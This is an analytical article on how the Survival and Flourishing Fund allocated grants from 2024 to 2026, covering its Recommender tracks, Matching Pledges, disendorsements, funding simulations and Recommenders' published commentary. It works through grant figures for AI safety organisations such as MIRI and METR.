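Before 2024, SFF's results showed how much each group was due to receive and, in most rounds, which donor would pay, but not which Recommenders had directed the money. Readers could not tell whether a $500,000 grant had been directed by one Recommender or by the whole panel.

For the 2024 round, SFF divided its twelve Recommenders into a Main Track of six people and two specialised tracks of three each. Recommenders on the Freedom Track look for work that keeps AI from concentrating authority in governments, companies or anywhere else, while those on the Fairness Track look for ways to use AI to help people who have little power. The 2024 and 2025 results list a separate amount for each track, and the 2025 results also give the terms of a new kind of grant, the Matching Pledge.

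### Three tracks and an average

Applicants can flag an application for freedom, fairness or both, but Recommenders in every track can fund any eligible application. The amount in a track's column therefore shows how much money that track's Recommenders directed, but little about the subject of the work. In its 2025 results, the Survival and Flourishing Fund warned that Recommenders had crossed track boundaries so often that the per-track distinctions were "less meaningful".

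Applications that flagged fairness, alone or together with freedom, received $14.31 million in 2025. The Fairness Recommenders directed only $1.8 million, so at least $12.5 million of that money came from the other columns.

The fourth column is for the Synthetic Mean Recommender, software that averages the curves of all twelve people and allocates money as a thirteenth Recommender. It partly offsets the S-Process's tendency to favour projects with one keen supporter. Suppose each of the twelve gives a 10 to a favourite that everyone else scores at 0, and all twelve give a 6 to another group. Each favourite averages less than 1, while that group averages 6. The Synthetic Mean Recommender therefore funds the group first, whereas the real Recommenders start with their favourites and may never get to it.

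Something like this seems to have happened in 2024. The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists $97,000 for The Future Society, $70,000 for Pour Demain and $27,000 for History Lab, all from the Synthetic Mean Recommender and none from a track. In 2025, the same software accounted for $676,000 of FAR AI's $919,000 and $431,000 of the $756,000 for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI).

A zero in this column is harder to interpret. In 2025, SecureDNA received a recommendation of $1,500,000, nearly all from the Main Track and none from the Synthetic Mean Recommender. Its average score may have been low. But every curve falls as an organisation receives money, so the Main Track's recommendation may already have covered the full amount the average would have justified.

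SFF also described the 2024 calculation as an "equal weighted average" of the curves, but said that in 2025 it weighted the curves so that each Recommender had equal influence. These can be different calculations. In a plain average, a Recommender who scores in the hundreds has far more influence than one who scores from 1 to 10, which the 2025 weighting would prevent. SFF does not say whether it changed the method or only the wording.

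The Fairness Recommenders added most of the applications funded in 2024 that had no Speculation Grant. Nine of the 80 recipients that year had no Speculation Grant, and eight of them got money from the Fairness Track. Together these eight received $1.87 million of the $2.26 million that the Fairness Recommenders directed. They included JUSTICE, which got $258,000, and a Brown University laboratory, which got $326,000, both from the Fairness Track alone.

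So more than 80 percent of the Fairness money went to groups that no Speculator had approved. This is strong evidence that the Speculators, left to themselves, would have excluded most of what these three people wanted to fund. By contrast, six recipients had no Speculation Grant in 2025, and the Fairness Track gave them a total of $5,000. Speculators may have learned what the new track's Recommenders wanted to fund, or the 2025 Recommenders may have been less interested in searching outside the approved list. Only one named member, Irene Solaiman, served on the track in both years.

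### When disendorsements began

Each asterisk in SFF's tables stands for one Recommender's disendorsement, except that in 2025 two asterisks could mean two or more. The earliest example is in the results for the first half of 2022, where SFF put an asterisk next to $100,000 for the Earth Law Center.

SFF had dropped the veto one round earlier, and its results for that round do not mention asterisks.

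Recommenders have used them rarely. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2022-H2 S-Process Recommendations* has none, and neither do the results of the two 2023 rounds. The main rounds of 2024 and 2025 added three more disputed recommendations:

| Recipient | Year | Amount | Asterisks | Who directed the money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charter Cities Institute | 2024 | $119,000 | 2 | Freedom |
| Ovelle Bio | 2025 | $667,000 | 2 | Main, Synthetic Mean |
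| Zig Zag Technology | 2025 | $30,000 | 1 | Freedom |

The asterisks do not reduce the amount. Ovelle Bio, a biotechnology company, got $108,000 from the Synthetic Mean Recommender, whose average includes the scores of the people who objected. Their low scores would have lowered the average, but enough colleagues must have scored the company highly to offset them.

A grant without an asterisk is weak evidence of agreement, because objections depend heavily on who is on the panel. The Charter Cities Institute received $261,000 in early 2022 and $315,000 in early 2023 without an asterisk, but two people objected to a much smaller sum in a later round. The Recommenders had changed between those rounds, though the institute may have changed too. The Earth Law Center got an asterisk in 2022 but none in late 2023, when the Survival and Flourishing Fund listed $24,000 for it.

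SFF does not publish the objectors' names or reasons with the results. Its cumulative list also omits the asterisks for all three later cases, so a donor who reads only that list would not learn that anyone had objected.

### MIRI's row and the Matching Pledges

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) received one of the largest recommendations of 2025, and nearly every feature of the new table appears in its row.

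The recommendation for MIRI totals $1,607,000. The Freedom Track's three recommenders, one of them anonymous, directed $1,561,000 of it, or 97 percent, and the Main Track directed the other $46,000. The Fairness Track and the Synthetic Mean Recommender contributed nothing. The Main Track's amount may be small for reasons other than its recommenders' opinion of MIRI. Soares, who works there, was on that track and presumably could not fund his own employer, and the others may have seen that the Freedom Track was already funding it.

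The $215,000 in round brackets next to the total is an earlier Speculation Grant that counts towards the recommendation. The remaining $1,392,000, in curly brackets, is a Matching Pledge. A second table lists the pledge's rate as 1x and its deadline as 31 December 2025. Tallinn would pay MIRI one dollar for every dollar it raised elsewhere by that date, up to $1,392,000.

MIRI could therefore have received the full $1,607,000 or very little of it. If the $215,000 was also conditional, as the cumulative list suggests, none of the money was guaranteed.

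Applicants choose the rate themselves, from 0.25x to 4x. To find out how much a group has to raise, divide the pledge by the rate:

| Recipient | Pledge | Rate | Outside donations needed for the full pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAR AI | $719,000 | 0.25x | $2,876,000 |
| GovAI | $696,000 | 0.25x | $2,784,000 |
| MIRI | $1,392,000 | 1x | $1,392,000 |
| Alignment in Complex Systems Research Group | $306,000 | 1.5x | $204,000 |
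| Flourishing Future Foundation | $270,000 | 3x | $90,000 |

GovAI's $756,000 recommendation consisted of a $60,000 Speculation Grant and a $696,000 pledge. GovAI would get $250,000 of the pledge if it raised $1 million by its deadline. The Flourishing Future Foundation could get more than $250,000 by raising $90,000.

SFF's software raised the scores of applicants who accepted a match, to account for the outside money they would have to raise. At 0.25x, each dollar from Tallinn comes with four from other people, so a low rate, which looks like a bad deal for the recipient, presumably earned a bigger boost. SFF has not published the formula in its results, so it is hard to compare groups with and without pledges. Some of MIRI's $1,607,000 may reflect the boost, but there is no way to tell how much.

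The boost makes sense if the pledge persuades people to give who otherwise wouldn't. But a low rate is safest for a group that already expects to raise a lot. Suppose a group is confident of raising $3 million next year with or without a match. It can accept a pledge of $700,000 at 0.25x, get the higher score and collect the full amount, even though the pledge brings in no new donors. A small group that needs the match to attract donors would take a much bigger risk at the same rate.

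SFF also says the programme aims to make recipients less dependent on SFF. A pledge might help with that even if the outside money isn't new, since a group has to keep fundraising to collect the pledged money.

Recommendations in the 2025 round totaled $34.33 million. Of this, $9.71 million (28 percent) required matching, with $8.83 million in 29 new Matching Pledges and $0.88 million in Speculation Grants. To collect the full $8.83 million, the 29 groups would have had to raise about $15.4 million in total, of which four groups with a matching rate of 0.25x would have had to raise $9.1 million.

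Neither the 2025 announcement nor the cumulative list includes the amount recipients claimed. The last deadline was 30 September 2026, but in mid-November the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) still listed the pledges at their original size, regardless of how much each group had collected. SFF expected to distribute $34.92 million, including the excess from large Speculation Grants. The total would have been about $25.2 million if no one had met the conditions, so the true amount could be anywhere between the two.

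The round's official total is a maximum, even if some recipients have announced that they met their targets. Anyone who adds it to a record of Tallinn's giving should label it as a maximum.

### The Freedom Track's $13.99 million

SFF publishes an estimate for each track before a round. These are the estimates and the results, in millions of dollars:

| | 2024 estimate | 2024 result | 2025 estimate | 2025 result | 2025 average per Recommender |
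|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main (6 people) | 3–10 | 11.78 | 6–12 | 14.97 | 2.50 |
| Freedom (3 people) | 1–3 | 3.29 | 2–4 | 13.99 | 4.66 |
| Fairness (3 people) | 1–3 | 2.26 | 2–4 | 1.80 | 0.60 |
| Synthetic Mean | none | 1.69 | none | 3.58 | 3.58 |

In 2025, the Freedom Recommenders directed three and a half times as much funding as the top of their estimated range. The average Freedom Recommender directed nearly twice as much as the average Main Recommender and almost eight times as much as the average Fairness Recommender. In 2024, the average Freedom Recommender directed a little more than half as much as the average Main Recommender.

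Tallinn's curves set how much funding each Recommender can direct, so he probably decided to trust the Freedom Recommenders much more than SFF had expected. Two of the three, Mowshowitz and Nell Watson, had also served on the track in 2024, so he had seen a full round of their work before he set his curves.

This is probably part of the explanation, but several other things could have raised the figure. One is that the round totaled $34.33 million, much more than planned. At the top of the estimates, the Freedom Track would have directed $4 million out of $20 million, or a fifth. A fifth of $34.33 million is about $6.9 million, which leaves roughly $7 million that the round's size doesn't explain.

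A track's total also depends on its Recommenders' own curves. A Recommender who sees only $1 million of worthwhile opportunities will stop there, however much the Funder trusts them. If Tallinn valued all twelve Recommenders equally, but the Fairness Recommenders lost interest early and the Freedom Recommenders kept finding groups they wanted to support, more money would still go to the Freedom Track. The Fairness Track's low total is as consistent with this explanation as with Tallinn having a low opinion of its Recommenders.

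Tallinn could make final adjustments to the amounts the software produced, and the four columns still add up to each group's total. If he increased a grant, the extra money must appear in one of the columns, but a reader can't tell whether a Recommender or Tallinn put it there.

Each column also combines the recommendations of several people. If two of the three Freedom Recommenders each directed as much as the average member of the Main Track, the third directed about $9 million. In that case, Tallinn would have had great confidence in one person and ordinary confidence in the other two.

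At least about $4 million of the $13.99 million was conditional, so the Freedom Recommenders may have moved much less money than that total. For example, the Main Track put only $46,000 into MIRI, so at least $1,346,000 of MIRI's $1,392,000 pledge must have come from the Freedom Track. The same calculation for every pledge gives the $4 million minimum.

The curves Tallinn drew for each Recommender would resolve most of this. SFF lets Recommenders share their own inputs, but those are their curves for organisations, which are separate from Tallinn's curves for the Recommenders.

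The Freedom Recommenders did not keep entirely to their theme. Applications that flagged freedom received $11.82 million from all columns combined. Even if the Freedom Track supplied all of that, its remaining $2.17 million must have gone to applications that did not flag freedom.

### What a larger round would have funded

After the 2024 and 2025 rounds, SFF also published lists of "further funding opportunities" for other donors. For 2025, it reran the simulation twice, with $5 million and then $15 million more than Tallinn had given. The results show which groups would have received the extra money.

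Tallinn's curves for the Recommenders extended only $5 million past the final budget. The $5 million simulation uses the curves as he drew them. For the remaining $10 million of the $15 million simulation, SFF divided the money among the Recommenders in proportions it derived from his curves, so most of that simulation's results are an extrapolation. If his curves favoured one Recommender over another by two to one, for instance, the first would presumably direct twice as much of the remaining money.

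SFF published an amount only if it was at least $100,000 or at least 10 percent of the group's base request. Any listed amount under $100,000 must therefore be at least 10 percent of the base request. For example, the Association for Computing Machinery is listed at $20,000 in the larger simulation, so it must have asked for about $200,000 or less.

METR has the largest amount in the $15 million simulation. It would have received an extra $220,000 from a round $5 million larger and an extra $1,210,000 from one $15 million larger. The second amount includes the first, since the published sums in the larger simulation add up to about $14.2 million. Together with METR's actual recommendation, this gives three points on a curve:

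| Size of the round | METR's total | METR's share of the money added since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| $34.33M | $548,000 | – |
| $39.33M | $768,000 | 4.4% |
| $49.33M | $1,758,000 | 9.9% |

In the actual round, METR's share was 1.6 percent. Its share of each further dollar grows with the budget even though every Recommender's curve for METR goes down, so the other groups' curves must fall faster. As smaller organisations got all the money they could use, giving more to METR still seemed worthwhile. The change of method after the first $5 million may also explain part of the increase.

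MIRI's recommendation was almost three times as large as METR's, but MIRI would have received only another $30,000 in the smaller simulation and another $160,000 in the larger one. By the panel's scores, the round had already funded most of what the panel wanted to fund at MIRI, but very little of what it wanted to fund at METR. A donor who looked only at the 2025 results would probably have concluded the opposite.

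The list also includes groups that the 2025 round did not fund. The International Association for Safe and Ethical Artificial Intelligence would have received $360,000 of the extra $5 million, and Manifold for Charity, which receives Manifund's grants, would have received $580,000.

A group's jump from nothing to $580,000 is odd when the budget grows by only 15 percent. This could happen if a Recommender's curve for the group was nearly flat and started just below the point where the money ran out. Or Tallinn may have removed the grant in his final adjustments and the simulation put it back. Either way, a group missing from the results can still have had a fairly strong recommendation from someone on the panel.

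This list is probably more useful to an outside donor than the main table, because it addresses the value of additional donations. SFF says little about the list's limits. The scores date from the round, so a group that has since found another donor would still look underfunded. SFF asked anyone who made a significant contribution after reading the list to get in touch.

### The 2026 rounds

SFF planned to distribute $20 million to $40 million in 2026. The Main Round, estimated at $14 million to $28 million, kept the three tracks. Its Main Track had six Recommenders and $10 million to $20 million to allocate, according to Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF 2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement*. The Freedom and Fairness Tracks each had three Recommenders again and $2 million to $4 million.

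The new element was a set of three theme rounds, also with $2 million to $4 million each:

- **Climate change.** SFF considers AI's present effect on the environment tiny but thinks it could become much larger, for better or worse. The round was open to all climate work, including carbon capture and ecosystem restoration.
- **Animal welfare.** SFF is "highly confident that animals are sentient" and suggests that the way people treat animals now may influence how AI systems later treat sentient life.
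- **Human self-enhancement.** This covers research on technologies that improve people's bodies and minds, especially their intelligence, as a way for humans to keep pace with AI.

A track's Recommenders can fund anything in the Main Round, but each theme round has its own panel of people who know the field and consider only applications to that round. A climate group, for example, will compete with other climate groups rather than with MIRI. This should prevent a repeat of 2025, when so much money crossed the boundaries between tracks.

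Every applicant still needs a Speculation Grant to be sure of consideration, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) appointed no specialised Speculators for the themes. The climate and animal projects that the experts were guaranteed to see were therefore chosen by Speculators whom Tallinn or an SFF advisor had picked mostly for their judgement about other subjects. SFF reminded Speculators that the new rounds might fund proposals that earlier rounds would have rejected. Speculators could also move an application into a theme round if they thought it had a better chance there. The 2024 Fairness Track suggests that the experts may want to look beyond the applications Speculators approved.

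SFF expected to announce results for the Main Round in September and for the theme rounds by the end of November. By mid-November it had published the Main Round results. It expected to distribute $63.64 million in association with that round, more than twice the top of the estimate.

The cumulative list separates the two Funders' amounts, which shows where the increase came from. Tallinn's add up to about $34.1 million, almost exactly what he was recommended to give in 2025, and Moskovitz's to about $29 million. SFF named only Tallinn as the Funder when it invited applications, so groups that applied in April had no reason to expect a second donor of that size.

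About $9 million of Tallinn's money is in Matching Pledges across 39 entries. This is 26 percent of his total, compared with 28 percent the year before. The list shows no matching conditions on Moskovitz's money. This difference affects recipients such as the Effective Institutions Project, which has $1,723,000 from Moskovitz and $133,000 from Tallinn without conditions, plus $336,000 from Tallinn that it must match.

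METR has the largest pledge, $1,426,000, on top of an unconditional $775,000. The total, $2,201,000, is about four times its 2025 recommendation. This increase is consistent with the larger of the two 2025 simulations, in which METR gained more than any other group, although different Recommenders may have had different reasons.

MIRI appears in the 2026 list only as the receiving charity for two other projects, AI Impacts and the Eisenstat Research Program. Whether it applied is not public, so the change from $1,607,000 to no recommendation of its own is not evidence that the panel came to view it less favorably.

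Tallinn has also used matching outside the rounds. Survival and Flourishing Corp is offering a prize of $5 million to $20 million for starting inspections in which leading AI laboratories check each other's security before they deploy new models. Tallinn will contribute at least $5 million, and up to $5 million more at a 1:2 matching rate. The prize reaches its $20 million maximum if other donors give $10 million and he adds one dollar for every two of theirs.

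The Main Round funded some work close to the new themes. The Earth Species Project, which studies animal communication, received $111,000 from the two Funders, and Compassion Aligned Machine Learning received $457,000. SFF's homepage had no results for the theme rounds in mid-November 2026, two weeks before they were due. SFF planned to pay the theme-round grants by the end of March 2027.

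## 2024 to 2026: what later Recommenders have written

Since 2019, SFF has let Recommenders publish their own first and final scores, as long as they protect applicants and anonymous colleagues. Publishing both would show how a Recommender's views changed during the round. If a group's score fell from 8 to 3, for example, readers could tell that something the Recommender heard or read had cost that group money.

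One Recommender's published scores are more likely to reveal a colleague's now than when the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) wrote the rule. In early 2023 SFF listed one amount per group for a panel of six, but since 2024 it has listed amounts for tracks as small as three. If a track of three people gives a group $100,000, and two of them publish scores that value the group at zero, the third must have directed the whole sum.

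The Survival and Flourishing Fund named two of the three Freedom Track members in 2025, as it had in 2024. If those two released their scores, readers could work out most of what the anonymous member had funded.

### More applications in the same amount of time

Mowshowitz served again in 2024 and 2025, both times on the Freedom Track. In 2021 he had struggled to find enough good uses for the money. Mowshowitz (2024), in *Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund 2024 Round*, reports that the 2024 round drew more than twice as many applications, that they were better, and that nearly every group wanted to grow. He knew early on that his share would run out before he had funded all the groups he considered obvious choices.

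He had no more time than in 2021. Each track held three or four meetings of three hours, and each Recommender had well over 100 applications to evaluate. About $1 million depended on his judgement alone. He read most applications once and looked at a few of the links. When he investigated a group further, he usually spent 30 to 60 minutes on the phone with it.

He therefore looked for signs of quality that were quick to check and hard to fake, such as an impressive piece of work or a recommendation from someone he trusted. He admits that this favours insiders and doubts he corrected for it enough. He also gave low priority to programmes that train new researchers, partly because he expected other Recommenders to fund them. Among the groups he liked, he favoured those that other donors would find hard to judge.

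Some applicants seemed to have followed the advice in his 2021 post and asked for far more than they had ever spent. He went through the applications again to correct for this, helped by a software change that let Recommenders build a curve from several straight lines.

Suppose two groups can each make good use of $100,000, but one asks for $100,000 and the other for $500,000. On the old straight-line curves, a Recommender who values the first dollar to each group at 10 and stops funding when the value falls to 4 gives the first group $60,000 and the second $300,000. With the new curves, the Recommender can keep both groups at 10 up to $100,000 and drop them to almost nothing after that, so each gets $100,000. Mowshowitz guesses that asking for more still helps a little on average, though it backfired with at least one Recommender.

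The Synthetic Mean Recommender made the shortage of time worse. Everyone's scores now counted towards a group's average, so Recommenders could no longer safely ignore subjects they knew nothing about. Mowshowitz scored every application for this reason and gave most of them middling scores. Some of the $1.69 million that the Synthetic Mean Recommender directed that year must therefore have been based on scores that he, and probably others, gave after a single reading.

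He also found the Freedom Track isolating, because he could compare notes with only two people. When he asked how much weight to give to freedom, he was told to give it some, but not to the exclusion of everything else. He moved the few applications that made a strong case on freedom up his ranking and otherwise funded what he thought was best, which helps explain why the track's money went to so many kinds of work.

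Mowshowitz's summary of the algorithm supports the strict rotation that SFF's 2023 description suggested, with Recommenders taking turns until a share set by Tallinn runs out. In the worked example, this makes no difference if Recommenders R1 and R2 have separate favourites. If both favour organisation A most, R2 gets a turn before R1 has fully funded A. R2 then spends $10,000 on A, and organisation C ends up with $10,000 instead of $20,000. Mowshowitz may have simplified the rule for his readers.

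### A guide for other donors

Mowshowitz put his opinions of particular groups in a separate guide, *The Big Nonprofits Post* (2024), which covers dozens of organisations, mostly from the SFF round. In each entry he names the group's focus and leader, rates its need for money and his confidence in it, and usually gives his reasons in a paragraph or two.

A group's need is "low" if less than about $250,000 could cover it, "medium" if it falls between that and about $2 million, and "high" if the group could probably use more. "High" confidence means that he knows enough to be sure the group is at least a good choice. A "low" rating is still praise, since most applicants did not make the list, and it often reflects how little time he had to check.

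He wrote the guide to help the groups in it, so he left out those he had nothing helpful to say about. He also left out groups that asked him to, in several cases after he had written the entry. A missing group may therefore be one he disliked, one he didn't have time to cover or one that wanted privacy. He does not say how much of his own share went to any recipient.

Some of the reasons are secret too. He writes that the Effective Institutions Project (EIP), which works on AI governance, helped improve safety practices at a major AI company. He says he confirmed this from private information and agreed to keep the details confidential. This is more than SFF's table offers, but readers cannot check his claim.

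*The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* (Mowshowitz, 2025) combines what Mowshowitz learned in two rounds and adds groups that applied to neither, so a listing is no longer evidence that a group applied to SFF. He promises to remove any group that asks.

He recommends SFF to large donors, who can join a round as a Funder with at least $250,000. He also gives a reason for the fund's existence that does not appear in its announcements. Tallinn wanted to be able to tell people truthfully that grant decisions were out of his hands, so that he would not have to wonder whether everyone he met was asking for money. That explains why the procedure is so elaborate, but what he tells people is not entirely true, because Tallinn can adjust the final amounts.

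Mowshowitz is open about his own interests. He lists Balsa Research, which he runs, first in both editions and warns readers about his ties to several other entries. In 2024, Balsa received a $33,000 recommendation, all from the Freedom Track. If SFF still barred Recommenders from funding their own groups, the money came from one or both of his colleagues.

He also lists Psychosecurity Ethics, a project on AI and psychological manipulation, and writes that he was excited to help fund it. He calls its leader "Neil Watson", presumably meaning Nell Watson, who served on the track with him. The project received $38,000, again only from the Freedom Track. Both sums are small, and the third member may have liked both projects. But on a panel of three, funding for a member's own project depends on the other two, who have to work with that member throughout the round, and the entry does not mention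 the connection.

### His ratings and SFF's amounts

The ratings describe what a group could still use after SFF's round, so they should not match the grants exactly. In 2025, for instance, Mowshowitz rated the AI Futures Project's need as "none right now", partly because SFF had just recommended $2,035,000 for it. Other entries explain amounts that would otherwise be puzzling:

| Group | Year | Need | Confidence | From the Freedom Track | Total recommended |
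|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | 2024 | None | High | $2,000 | $204,000 |
| METR | 2025 | High | High | $265,000 | $548,000 |
| MIRI | 2024 | High | High | $54,000 | $54,000 |
| MIRI | 2025 | High | High | $1,561,000 | $1,607,000 |
| Alignment in Complex Systems (ACS) | 2024 | Medium | Medium | $12,000 | $64,000 |
| ACS | 2025 | Medium | High | $689,000 | $706,000 |
| PIBBSS | 2025 | High | Low | $1,002,000 | $1,014,000 |

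Mowshowitz thought METR did great work, despite the $2,000 figure. Its budget was outgrowing SFF's, and he expected donors outside the field to see its value, so he saved his money for groups with fewer other sources of funding. He still valued small contributions to groups like METR as public endorsements, and the $2,000 may have been one. By the time he published the guide, METR had found major funding elsewhere.

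His ratings of MIRI did not change between the two editions, while the Freedom Track's support for it grew 29-fold. In 2024 he wrote that MIRI needed more than he had to give. The track's members had over four times as much to give in 2025, which explains part of the increase but far from all.

The guide also helps explain why the Main Track directed only $46,000 to MIRI in 2025. It lists Malo Bourgon as one of MIRI's leaders, and Bourgon sat on the Main Track alongside Soares, so two of the track's six members presumably had to stay out of the decision.

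The guide comes closest to explaining a grant in its entry on ACS. Mowshowitz writes that he already liked the group in 2024, that it had since produced *Gradual Disempowerment* and other good work, and that he ranked it very highly in the round. The Freedom Track's support for ACS rose from $12,000 to $689,000. The increase fits his account, but readers cannot tell how much of the $689,000 was due to his evaluation.

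The Freedom Track directed more than $1 million to PIBBSS, which runs fellowships for new AI safety researchers, even though Mowshowitz gave low priority to training that year and thought the group should have had bigger successes by then. Much of that money probably came from a colleague's recommendations or Tallinn's final adjustments. Even a few sentences by one Recommender can therefore expose a colleague's choices, as SFF worries scores would.

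By his own account, Mowshowitz directed less to EIP in 2025 than he later wished he had, because of "quirks about the way matching funds worked" and his attempts to allow for them in his curves. The recommendation for EIP was $378,000, but $358,000 of that was a pledge at 0.25x, so EIP had to raise $1,432,000 elsewhere to collect the full amount. The $378,000 therefore doesn't reflect every panel member's considered opinion of EIP.

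### Benjamin Todd on the other big donor

Benjamin Todd, a Main Track Recommender in 2024, also wrote for donors after the round. He wrote less about individual groups than about Good Ventures, Dustin Moskovitz's foundation, which he believed supplied more than half of philanthropic money for AI safety. Good Ventures had recently stopped funding several kinds of work, and Todd estimated that groups doing such work faced a bar 1.5 to 3 times higher in SFF's round than they otherwise would have.

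Recommended grants in the 2024 round came to $19.01 million, above the estimate of $5 million to $15 million. SFF reported this without comment, but Todd attributes the increase to the number of good opportunities that Good Ventures had left open. His explanation also means that a group's grant could depend on what a donor outside the round had decided.

Todd pointed donors to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2024 S-Process Round* (2024), a simulation of what the panel would have funded with another $5 million or $10 million. He warned that it was not very reliable, because Recommenders had thought less carefully about groups that fell just outside the budget. Mowshowitz, a member of the panel, thought MIRI could use more than $2 million, but in the simulation MIRI received no grant large enough for SFF to publish, even with the extra $10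 million.

### A complaint from the 2026 panel

Scott Alexander, a Recommender in 2024, wrote on his blog in *Open Thread 428* (2026) that he would help evaluate that year's applications. He invited readers to apply but did not say there how he judges applicants.

The fullest account of the 2026 round is *SFF is very suboptimal* (2026), by a Main Track Recommender whom a fellow Recommender calls Zach. He published it before the Funders had decided the grants. He praises the basic idea of letting several people compete for a donor's trust, but thinks SFF carries it out badly. He guesses, based partly on earlier rounds, that the grants achieve somewhat more than half of what a better system could achieve with the same money.

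SFF had told Recommenders to expect 30 hours of work. One task was to spend an hour glancing at 150 to 200 applications and scoring each from 0 to 4 for interest. At 200 applications, that is 18 seconds each. Zach thinks he read none of the applications in full, and says Recommenders often relied on AI summaries. Because Funders set the budgets at the end, Recommenders who wanted more influence had a reason to work well beyond the 30 hours.

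Ethan Ashkie, who runs SFC, replied with corrections. He wrote that Recommenders had to skim all of the roughly 200 proposals but form opinions on only 50, and that they had tools for dividing up the work. He also said that staff had written the confusing short names that Zach blamed on AI. Ashkie found four cases in which the software had damaged Zach's notes, and offered to help restore them. He defended the long application form, arguing that a shorter one would attract more careless applications. He answered several details well, but did not dispute that there was too little time to read most proposals closely.

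Ashkie also gave the number of proposals the panel had, which SFF's announcements omit. There were about 120 in 2025, and the results list 88 recipients, so roughly three in four received something. In 2026 the figures were about 200 and 115, or a little under three in five. Getting past the Speculators may well be harder for an applicant than getting a grant from the panel.

Zach's most serious criticism is that Recommenders' curves did not always express what they believed. One experienced colleague had drawn every curve so that further money was worth nothing once a group had received $1.7 million. This would have ended the colleague's support for even a favourite group at that amount, however well it could use more, but the colleague extended some curves after Zach objected. A Recommender replied that they might be this colleague and that the choice made more sense in context, but endorsed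 the rest of the criticism.

Zach said the problem was worst for Matching Pledges. SFF explained the details only at the end, and he suspected that several people had left the settings at their defaults. His account fits Mowshowitz's regret about EIP a year earlier. Two Recommenders in different rounds have reported that the matching system distorted scores. This is good evidence of a fault and a reason to be careful with any amount that includes a pledge.

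The Recommender who endorsed the criticism left out "the thing I was most concerned about", which SFF had suggested not writing about until it settled a policy in September. Zach mentions confusing new eligibility rules, some meant to limit the share of money going to advocacy, but neither he nor the Recommender says that these were the concern. SFF may have had a fair reason to ask the Recommender to wait until the policy was finished. Still, a donor reading the exchange that summer could not learn what had most worried a member of the panel.

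One commenter thought a private note would have been kinder to SFF. Another could not remember any other foundation whose grantmaker had publicly criticised it like this, and counted that in SFF's favour.

### Whose reasons are public

SFF named twelve different people as Recommenders for 2024 and 2025. At least two of them, Mowshowitz and Todd, have written about their rounds at length, and others may have discussed theirs in interviews or on social media. Neither Mowshowitz's posts nor the 2026 complaint includes a curve, although SFF's rule would have allowed one.

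Mowshowitz has written far more than anyone else, so his interests shape what outsiders know. He explains why he cares about mathematical approaches to AI safety and why he distrusts groups that pass money on to others. Readers could easily mistake these for the views of the whole panel, but in 2024 the Main Track directed $530,000 to the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, which passes money on to others, and $639,000 to the training programme MATS. The Freedom Track gave neither anything.

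This imbalance affects the Fairness Track most. In 2024, seven groups received recommendations only from that track, totaling $1.45 million, and none is in Mowshowitz's guide for that year. The largest recommendation was $365,000 for Emma Pierson's work at Berkeley, more than the Freedom Track directed to any group in that round.

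## What outsiders can work out from the record, and what they cannot

For most grants, outsiders have only SFF's numbers. They can use these to estimate how much of the money goes to AI and how much of Tallinn's giving passes through SFF, but the numbers are much less useful for finding out what a Recommender thought of a group.

### How much goes to AI

*SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (JuanGarcia, 2025) sorts that year's recipients by the kind of work they do. About $29.4 million of $34.2 million (86 percent) went to AI, and about $2.6 million (a little over 7 percent) went to biosecurity. The rest went to causes such as fertility, longevity, forecasting and mathematics.

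JuanGarcia looked briefly at each group's website, considered only its work from the last two years, and assigned it to one or two causes. The minimum for a cause counts only the groups that clearly work mainly or entirely on it. The maximum also includes the full amount for every group that splits its work between that cause and another. Each published share is the average of the minimum and the maximum.

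Suppose a group that works on both AI and biosecurity receives a $500,000 grant. The grant adds nothing to either cause's minimum and $500,000 to both maximums, so the averages put $250,000 under each cause. This amounts to assuming that every such group splits its grant evenly. Readers can't confirm this from SFF's purpose column, because general support can go to either kind of work.

The range for AI's share, 82 to 89 percent, covers only the classifications JuanGarcia doubted, so it doesn't account for any group JuanGarcia confidently put in the wrong category. Some people would count Lightcone's $1,311,000 as AI safety work, while others would call a discussion forum community building. That choice changes AI's share by almost four percentage points. JuanGarcia expected corrections to change each share by no more than a few percent, which seems about right.

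JuanGarcia's total is also $103,000 below the sum of SFF's table, probably because it leaves out Forethought Research, which was recommended exactly that amount. Adding it back makes almost no difference to the shares.

JuanGarcia believed that earlier rounds were more varied, and had made a rougher tally for 2024. It has $15.0 million under AI, $0.6 million under biosecurity and $2.7 million under other causes, out of $21.1 million. AI's 71 percent share looks like strong evidence of a shift between 2024 and 2025.

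About $2.7 million of the 2024 money has no clear category, and even MIRI's category is blank. If all of that money went to AI, AI's share would be 84 percent. The tally puts another $520,000 under "Other" because it lists only the fiscal sponsor, Players Philanthropy Fund. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's current table lists that sum for the Tarbell Fellowship, a programme for journalists who cover AI.

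An older round is better evidence for JuanGarcia's view. In late 2022, at least $1.81 million of the $9.5 million in SFF's list went to groups that plainly work on something else:

- ALLFED, on food after a catastrophe;
- the Center for Election Science and the Unite America Institute, on elections;
- the Constructive Dialogue Institute, on conversation across political divides;
- Pronatalist.org, on birth rates;
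- PARPA, on how people do science.

AI's share was at most 81 percent, a figure that counts every doubtful case as AI. The same method gives 89 percent for 2025. The shift seems real, but smaller than the two tallies suggest.

The 2024 tally also preserves an earlier version of SFF's table. Recommendations in that version add up to $19.39 million, while SFF now reports $19.01 million. The difference comes from the removal of ten groups' recommendations, totaling $896,000, and the addition of $513,500 for Lightcone. The largest recommendation removed was $252,000 for the Global Priorities Institute at Oxford.

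SFF warned that some grants might fall through and others might appear later, but it does not mark the changes. It also renames entries. For example, the $505,000 now listed for the AI Futures Project was previously listed under "Cassandra Research". Finding out what SFF originally recommended requires an old copy of the page.

### Yearly totals

The yearly totals usually given for SFF are $20 million for 2021, $16 million for 2022, $33 million for 2023 and $41 million for 2024. In mid-November 2026 they did not appear on SFF's homepage, so it is unclear exactly what they include. The round totals that the Survival and Flourishing Fund announced and the giving that Tallinn reported each spring offer a way to check:

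| Year | Yearly figure | Announced rounds | Tallinn's reported giving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $20M | $19.4M | $22M |
| 2022 | $16M | $18.1M | $23M |
| 2023 | $33M | $42.3M | $44M |
| 2024 | $41M | $24.0M | $51M |

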